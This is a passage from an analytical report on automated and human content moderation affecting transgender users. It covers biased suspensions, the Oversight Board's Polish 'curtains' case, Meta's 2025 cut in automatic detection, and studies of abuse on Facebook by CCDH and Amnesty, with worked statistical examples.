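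Companies can measure such differences directly. According to press reports that Haimson and colleagues cite, Facebook researchers found in 2019 that a proposed system for Instagram was 50% more likely to automatically disable the accounts of Black users than those of white users. Managers reportedly stopped the research, and the company later introduced a similar system that it had not tested for racial bias.

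### Isolation, self-censorship and departure

People who lose an account can lose years of photos, event listings and contacts. Assigned Media reports that those who start again have to rebuild their following from nothing, which greatly reduces their reach. For a business, the harm is partly financial, as it was for Hanson.

The participant whose coming-out post was removed from Facebook told Haimson and colleagues that it was one more reminder that "trans people don't get a place on social media". Haimson and colleagues also quote a transgender disability advocate who wrote "I'm becoming invisible" after their Instagram posts stopped appearing under the hashtags used to reach other disabled and transgender people. Salty (2021), an online newsletter that studied removals on Instagram, concludes that they restrict marginalised people's ability to express themselves.

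Some users change their posts to avoid suppression. Thach and colleagues cite research on transfeminine TikTok users who do this, and Haimson and colleagues report that Black activists on Facebook have used slang, emojis and spare accounts for the same reason. One participant in the Haimson study thought that Facebook penalised even "yt people", an altered spelling of "white people". Others leave, including a Black woman whose post on racism disappeared and who said she had "found a safer platform".

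These choices depend on what people believe about the software, and those beliefs may be wrong. Mayworm et al. describe how users invent folk theories to explain removals that nobody has explained to them. Someone may stop writing "transgender" because they think the word got one of their posts removed, when the post actually broke a copyright rule. The evidence on effects comes mostly from interviews and quotations, so it shows that some people isolate themselves, censor themselves or leave, but not how many.

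Self-censorship could also make classifiers worse. In the earlier toy classifier, "transgender" appeared in 60 toxic comments and 90 harmless ones, and "My sister is transgender" scored 0.40. Suppose half the people who wrote the harmless comments start spelling the word "tr@ns" to be safe, while the abusive writers don't change their spelling. Only 45 harmless comments now contain the normal spelling, so the word becomes stronger evidence of abuse, and anyone who still writes "My sister is transgender" gets a score of 0.57.

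### Moderation by transgender communities

One response is for transgender people to run their own spaces. For *Trans-Centered Moderation*, Thach and colleagues interviewed 115 people who had created apps, sites or communities for transgender users. About 80% of these creators were transgender themselves. The creators vetted new members, appointed transgender moderators and shared decisions with their communities. Thach and colleagues call this approach trans-centred moderation, which also involves accepting that technology can't solve every social problem.

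Such moderators have much of the context that a classifier lacks. They know the slang, often know the two people involved, and can ask what was meant. They can therefore easily tell when an insult is a joke between friends and when a stranger has come to taunt people with "41%".

Moderators of transgender support groups still make mistakes. Trans Peer Network, a support group on the chat service Discord, welcomed a supposed activist who turned out to be a serial abuser with a history of defrauding transgender organisations. The moderators removed the person, but many members lost trust in them. A member of Trans Family Network, which connects transgender people and their families with allies, said that in large groups "the time to transphobia is measured in seconds, not days".

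The method is also hard to expand. Careful vetting takes a lot of unpaid work from the people who already get the abuse. Many groups also depend on a company such as Discord, which can suspend them. The interviews were with creators, not ordinary members, and they don't provide error rates to compare with Meta's. Thach and colleagues acknowledge that extremists can run their own communities in the same way. Reddit's r/GenderCritical also had volunteer moderators.

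Haimson and colleagues would rather bring some of this local knowledge to the big platforms. They suggest blurring doubtful posts instead of deleting them, applying different rules in private support groups, building special tools for marginalised users and involving those users in writing policy. A photo of surgical scars could then stay up in a group for people considering the operation. The researchers would not extend looser rules to private groups where conservatives share misinformation. This distinction is defensible if it depends on the harm a post does, but would look like favouritism if it depended on who belonged to the group.

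They doubt that user juries would help, because fewer than 1% of Americans are transgender. Even at 1%, a random jury of twelve would have only about an 11% chance of including a transgender member.

### Appeals and disclosure

EFF made eight recommendations for automated moderation in July 2026. It wants software to assist human moderators instead of replacing them, and companies to disclose when and how they use automation. It also wants companies to audit their systems regularly for bias, audit the vendors of any moderation tools they buy, and publish assessments of how their decisions affect human rights. Users should be able to appeal to a human and explain the context, according to EFF. It asks lawmakers not to require automated moderation or dictate design choices that favour particular opinions.

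The chance to explain a post matters for transgender users because the writer has much of the information a classifier lacks, such as who wrote the post, whom it was for and whether an insult was a joke. An appeal form with a text box could collect this information without the platform keeping a permanent list of who is transgender. Harassers would also lie in their appeals, but a reviewer who can see the conversation might notice.

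Human review alone does not ensure a correct decision. Several people looked at the two bare-chested photos before Meta removed them. Companies also automate appeals because human review is slow and expensive. A reasonable compromise would be to guarantee human review for decisions with the most serious consequences for users, such as suspending an account or deleting years of posts, and let software handle the first appeal against the removal of a single comment.

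The EU already goes further. Its Digital Services Act bars all but the smallest platforms from deciding complaints solely by automated means, and requires them to disclose any use of automation when they explain a restriction. Hanson's experience in Portugal raises the question of how well Meta follows these rules, though nothing published about her case proves that no human read her appeal.

Better disclosure would settle several of the arguments about the 2026 suspensions. For each one, Meta could record whether a classifier, a user report or a reviewer started the process, which rule it applied, and whether an appeal succeeded. Published totals for each combination would show, for example, whether the adult-content classifier produced most of the suspensions that Meta later reversed. The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* asks companies to keep testing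 automated systems on the users most at risk. The 13% average doesn't show results for those users separately.

Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* accuses platforms of frequently refusing to describe their automation or making misleading statements about it. Companies have reasons not to publish detailed figures, which could embarrass them or help spammers get around the filters. But a count of reversed suspensions by rule and by cause would hardly help spammers, and it would let the owner of a gay bar find out whether a machine, a rival or a moderator had closed the bar's page.

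## Hostile posts that platforms leave online

A hostile post can stay online for four reasons, and a better classifier would help with only some of them.

| Why the post stays up | Example | Is a classifier at fault? |
|---|---|---|
| The rule allows it | Someone calls transgender people mentally ill on Facebook after January 2025 | No |
| No system detects it | A stranger writes "41%" under a transgender woman's selfie | Yes, if a classifier scored the post and missed it, but not if the platform never ran one |
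| A system detects it but doesn't send it for review | A user reports a cruel joke, and software ranks the report too low to reach a person | Sometimes, since the ranking may be wrong or there may be too few reviewers |
| A reviewer clears it | A moderator doesn't understand the joke | No |

Several of these things can happen to the same post.

### A Polish joke about suicide

In April 2023, a Facebook user in Poland posted a picture of a curtain in the blue, pink and white stripes of the transgender flag. The Polish text on it read "Curtains that hang themselves" and "spring cleaning", followed by a heart. Linguists whom the Oversight Board consulted for *Post in Polish targeting trans people* said that the first phrase is a pun on suicide by hanging and that the second can mean getting rid of unwanted people. The user's profile said "I am a transphobe". The post got fewer than 50 reactions,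 most often a laughing face.

Eleven people reported the post, one of them twice, and three people appealed when Meta left it up.

| Complaints | Total | Closed by software | Reached a reviewer | Reviewers' decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 12 | 10 | 2 | Leave it up, both times |
| Appeals | 3 | 2 | 1 | Leave it up |

All three complaints that reached a human reviewer were filed under the rule on suicide and self-injury, not hate speech. Meta's software gave the first hate speech report low scores for severity and virality (how widely a post is spreading), then closed the later ones as duplicates.

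The first reason doesn't apply, at least on paper, because Meta's public rules banned statements supporting a protected group's death. The second probably does, since the Board mentions no automatic flag before users complained. The post contains no insult, and only the picture identifies the target. A list of known dogwhistles wouldn't have helped, because the Board's experts found no sign that curtains were an established code.

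After users reported the post, it stayed up because software had judged it to be minor and its virality score was low. The first reason was partly a classifier failure, since the post was a joke celebrating suicide. The virality score was accurate, but a system that ranks reports partly by reach will tend to neglect cruel posts with small audiences.

Closing duplicates also made the first decision matter more. Suppose a reviewer has a 30% chance of recognising the joke and removing the post. If 12 reviewers judge the post independently, the chance that at least one removes it is 1 − 0.7¹², or about 99%. If the first decision settles all 12 reports, the chance of removal stays at 30%. But closing duplicates protects transgender users from people who report their posts to harass them. If each reviewer has a 5% chance of wrongly removing a harmless post, the chance that at least one of 12 independent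 reviewers removes it is about 46%. The Oversight Board accepted the practice as reasonable for a large platform.

The reviewers may have allowed the post because they followed Meta's unpublished guidance, even though the public rule banned it. Meta told the Board that their decisions fitted "a strict application of our internal guidelines", which treated an attack on a flag alone as an attack on a concept and not on people. Meta reversed its decision on this post because the reference to hanging could only apply to people.

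In January 2024 the Board overturned Meta's original decision. It found that the post broke the rules on hate speech and suicide, and that the main problem was enforcement. It listed five signs that reviewers or software should have noticed, including the user's profile and the many complaints about a post that few people had reacted to. It also concluded that removal was justified even under the narrow Rabat test, given the hostility transgender people faced in Poland and their high risk of suicide.

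Meta had already removed the post after the Board selected the case, and in August 2023 it had disabled the account for repeated violations.

The Board made two formal recommendations. In Meta's *Polish Post Targeting Trans People*, the company agreed to the first, which was to state publicly that its ban on encouraging suicide covers groups as well as individuals. It was only "assessing feasibility" on the second, which was to tell reviewers that a flag can represent a group of people. Meta feared that relying on flags alone would remove legitimate speech. For example, someone who complains about seeing the flag on every bank in June may only be tired of corporate marketing. But the Board wanted the guidance to apply only to posts that also contain a banned attack, which addresses most of that concern.

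### Meta's 2025 cut in automatic detection

Until January 2025, Meta used software to look for violations of all its rules. It then announced that the software would concentrate on "illegal and high-severity violations", such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation and fraud. For less serious violations, Meta would generally wait for somebody to report a post. It also required higher confidence for removals and loosened its rules on gender identity.

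Meta's reason was over-moderation. Its announcement estimated that one or two of every ten removals might have been mistakes.

The change lets many more posts stay up because no system detects them, even if Meta's classifiers are excellent. It also makes Meta depend on users, who report very little. The two videos in the Board's 2025 cases drew only ten reports between them, though many thousands of people saw them. A hostile post in a group where everyone agrees with it may get no reports.

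Meta's automatic removals fell from 35 million in the six months before its policy change to 17.2 million in the six months after, according to Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*. User reports rose only from 3 million to 3.5 million, so they replaced very little of the lost enforcement. GCN's *Removal of hateful content on Meta dropped 79% following LGBTQ+ policy changes* reports an even larger drop in removals of hateful content alone. Some of the decline must come from the looser rules, because Meta has no reason to remove posts it now allows.

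In May 2025, Meta reported that enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. A company can halve its mistakes by removing half as much, without making its classifier more accurate. Suppose 15% of automatic removals are wrong both before and after the change. With the removal figures above, mistakes fall from about 5.3 million to 2.6 million, while correct removals fall from about 29.8 million to 14.6 million. Meta's figure and the removal counts cover different places and periods, so this example doesn't prove that the classifier's accuracy stayed the same. To show an improvement, Meta would have to publish the share of removals that were wrong.

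Meta also publishes prevalence, an estimate of the share of views that go to posts that break its rules. In the same report, the prevalence of bullying and harassment on Facebook rose slightly, from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08%. Meta said the January changes had little effect, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Harmful content surges on Meta platforms after policy rollbacks report says*. It later said that the prevalence of hate speech was stable throughout 2025.

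A stable prevalence figure can hide an increase in views of hateful posts if the platform's rule has changed. In a hypothetical example, 20 of every 100,000 views are of posts that break Meta's hate speech rule, and 5 of those 20 are of posts that call transgender people mentally ill. Meta then allows that claim, so prevalence should drop to 15. If it stays at 20, views of the hate that is still banned have risen by a third. Prevalence is also an average over everyone's views, so it could stay flat while a small group such as transgender people encountered far more abuse.

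### Eight million comments on politicians' pages

In June 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, published a study called *Safety Off*. According to *Threats Against Politicians Skyrocketed After Meta Changed Its Speech Rules* (2026), it used the Facebook pages of the 50 Republicans and 50 Democrats in the US House of Representatives with the most followers. The researchers collected nearly 8 million comments from the six months before and after Meta's rule changes. They used the language models GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.1 to find comments that probably broke Meta's rules on violence, hateful conduct or harassment.

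They applied Meta's current rules to both periods, so looser rules can't explain the results. This also avoids an objection Meta made to an earlier study, in which the Anti-Defamation League (ADL) ran an antisemitism classifier and Perspective on 337,763 comments to Jewish members of Congress. Meta said its older rules would also have allowed all but one of the examples, according to JNS's *Report spike in Jew hatred towards Jewish lawmakers*.

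Headlines reported that threats and hate had quadrupled, but the total number of comments also rose, from 2.2 million to 5.6 million, partly because Meta had begun recommending more political content. The last two columns of the table divide CCDH's counts by the number of comments in each period to account for this increase.

| Category | Comments before | Comments after | Per 10,000 before | Per 10,000 after |
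|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent threats | 1,800 | 7,600 | 8 | 14 |
| Hateful conduct | 6,900 | 30,000 | 31 | 54 |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 71 | 71 |
| All abusive comments | 24,000 | 78,000 | 109 | 139 |

The rate of threats and hate rose by about 70%, while the rate of harassment didn't change. These rates are a better measure of whether moderation got worse than the raw counts, but the counts also matter because a politician's staff have to read every threat, however many polite comments arrive with it.

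Ynetnews reports that the models' labels were about 79% accurate when people checked them. If that means 79% of the flagged comments broke a rule, about 6,300 of the 30,000 hate flags were mistakes. A constant error rate would inflate the counts for both periods and couldn't by itself produce the rise, but the error rate may have changed with the topics people discussed. In the test by Nguyen and colleagues, GPT-4o mini wrongly flagged about a fifth of harmless comments, although their prompt didn't define hostility. The models could have flagged more harmless comments if more people wrote about the orders President Trump signed in early 2025 restricting transgender people's military service and participation in sport. The models could also have missed coded hostility in both periods.

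A before-and-after comparison on one platform also cannot separate Meta's changes from everything else that happened in American politics. Election campaigns can increase threats. Christopher's *Midterms highlight rise in hate speech* reports that the same group, since renamed the Center for Countering Digital Harm, found a fivefold rise in threats and wishes of harm against candidates on X before the 2026 midterms. But the 2024 campaign fell in the earlier period of the Facebook study, so it would have made the later increase smaller. Anger at the new administration is a more plausible alternative explanation. Running the same classifier on comments to the same politicians on another platform would help test it.

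Meta questioned the study's conclusions, said it couldn't comment fully without a detailed review, and pointed to its stable prevalence figures. Many of the comments CCDH had cited reportedly disappeared shortly before publication. If Meta removed them, it presumably agreed they broke its rules, so they had stayed up for one of the other three reasons.

The study doesn't count hostility to transgender people separately. Its hate category includes racist, sexist and homophobic slurs, according to Security Management's *Violent Threats on Facebook Quadruple Against U.S. Congressmen After Meta Cuts Back*. The House had only one openly transgender member in the period, Sarah McBride, who took her seat in January 2025. Because the researchers used Meta's current rules, a correct classifier would also ignore the claims about mental illness that Meta had just allowed. The study is therefore fairly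 good evidence that banned abuse of politicians became more common, but weak evidence about what transgender users encounter.

### Reported posts in Hungary

Amnesty International's *It Erodes My Soul*, published in September 2026, examines anti-LGBTI content on Facebook in Hungary, where the government had banned legal gender recognition and restricted Pride marches. Amnesty held a workshop with 14 LGBTI people in January 2025, then interviewed 14 LGBTI people and seven experts. It also used an earlier analysis of public posts, including 13,685 on Facebook. Researchers sorted the posts by theme and sentiment and found Facebook especially hostile compared with the other sources.

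Háttér Society, a Hungarian LGBTI organisation, reported hateful comments to Meta, including "Throw them off the bridge", "Death to the extreme genderfluid vermin" and one that called for the extermination of transgender people. When Háttér checked in March 2026, some of the comments were still online, some were gone, and it couldn't verify others.

Unlike the Polish pun, several of these comments are open calls for killing, which no standard in this debate protects and which Meta bans under both its old and new rules. Háttér had reported the comments, so Meta can't say that nobody pointed them out. Either the reports on those that stayed up never reached a reviewer, or a reviewer cleared them. Amnesty couldn't determine which, and doesn't say how many of the reported comments Meta left up.

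The report provides much less evidence that the 2025 changes made things worse. Its analysis of public posts ended in April 2024, before the changes. Háttér found its examples through a monitoring project that ran in 2023 and 2024, so Meta's earlier, stricter system had apparently failed to prevent them. Hungarian politics also became more hostile around the time of Meta's changes. One analysis Amnesty cites found that the share of governing politicians' Facebook posts linking Pride to security threats or child protection rose from 1.16% to 3.55% around the 2025 Pride ban.

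The interviews took place after the changes. People described seeing hostile posts even after they had blocked accounts and told Facebook they weren't interested. One transgender interviewee, Szofia, stayed off the site for a week at a time to recover from arguments. Fourteen interviews can show how such exposure affects people, but not how common it is. Some of the harm may come from recommendations rather than failures to remove posts. According to an internal Meta document, quoted by other researchers and cited by Amnesty, an angry reaction counted four times as much as a "like" in deciding whether to show someone similar posts.

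Like CCDH, Amnesty International doesn't count transgender targets separately. Its examples mix attacks on transgender people with attacks on drag performers and Pride marchers.

Meta told Amnesty in March 2026 that it had assessed the risks of its changes beforehand and had "reasonable, proportionate, and effective mitigations" in place. It didn't say what risks it had found in Hungary. When Amnesty sent its conclusions in late July, Meta replied that it couldn't answer in the time allowed, but offered to review the comments if Amnesty supplied links. That review would address individual comments but wouldn't explain why the original reports had failed.

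### Surveys of users

In June 2025, the campaign groups UltraViolet, GLAAD and All Out published a survey of more than 7,000 users in 86 countries. According to Amnesty International, 75% of LGBTI respondents said harmful content had increased since Meta's changes, and 77% of all respondents felt less safe expressing themselves.

The most widely repeated figure, 92%, is less clear because sources differ on whom it covers and whether it includes worry about the future. All Out's *Meta*, a petition page, states that 92% of LGBT+ users feel less safe on Meta's platforms. Amnesty attributes the 92% to respondents in general and says they worried that harmful content would increase and felt less protected from it.

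The survey's organisers were campaigning against the changes and, with a wider coalition, had collected more than 136,000 petition signatures, according to UltraViolet's *New Report Finds Increase in Harmful Content on Meta Platforms*. People who already objected to the changes were probably more likely to respond, and those who had read that Meta now permitted more hostility might also have noticed it more. The answers are still useful evidence of fear, which can silence people even if hostile posts haven't increased. But they can't establish the size of any increase, and the LGBTQ results group transgender people with other LGBTQ people.

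There is also some evidence that the increase began before Meta acted. The European Observatory of Online Hate, in findings that Amnesty cites, dates a rise in toxic language to mid-December 2024. After Meta's changes, average toxicity stabilised at 30–40% above its November level, so the changes may have prolonged the existing rise.

### Did both kinds of error increase?

Marlena Wisniak, a digital rights lawyer who advises GLAAD, told Amnesty International that LGBTI people suffer disproportionately from "both false positives and false negatives". Both kinds of error could affect them disproportionately without both having increased since 2025. Raising the threshold on a single classifier should reduce false positives and increase false negatives.

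A platform that runs several moderation systems can leave more hostile posts online while also removing more harmless ones. In a hypothetical example, a platform hosts 1,000 hostile posts about transgender people and 9,000 harmless posts by them. It raises the threshold of its hate classifier, which may then miss more of the hostile posts. It also adds a filter for adult content, which may wrongly remove some of the harmless posts.

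| Error | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile posts left up | 400 | 600 |
| Harmless posts removed as hate | 200 | 100 |
| Harmless posts removed as adult content | 50 | 250 |
| All harmless posts removed | 250 | 350 |

The hate classifier now wrongly flags fewer posts overall, as the platform promised, but transgender users have more harmless posts removed and see more hostile ones.

Something like this may have happened at Meta, though the evidence comes from different groups and different years. The CCDH study suggests that more banned abuse stayed up in the first half of 2025, when Meta says its mistaken removals were falling. The wave of suspensions of queer venues' accounts came in 2026 and may have had little to do with the hate speech rules.

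A proper test would start with two random samples of posts, one from late 2024 and one from late 2026. Each would need hostile and harmless posts about transgender people, including those Meta had removed, and a matching set of posts about other subjects. People who didn't know which posts Meta had removed would label every post twice, first under the 2024 rules and then under the current ones. Researchers could then calculate the share of hostile posts left up and the share of harmless posts removed in each year. Applying the same rules to both years would let them distinguish worse enforcement from looser rules.

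Only Meta holds the removed posts. The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from large platforms to study risks such as discrimination, so they could ask for these samples. Meta's records of each decision would also show which of the four reasons applied to each hostile post that stayed up. Researchers would need to count suspended accounts separately, because a test of individual posts could miss the loss of a whole page.
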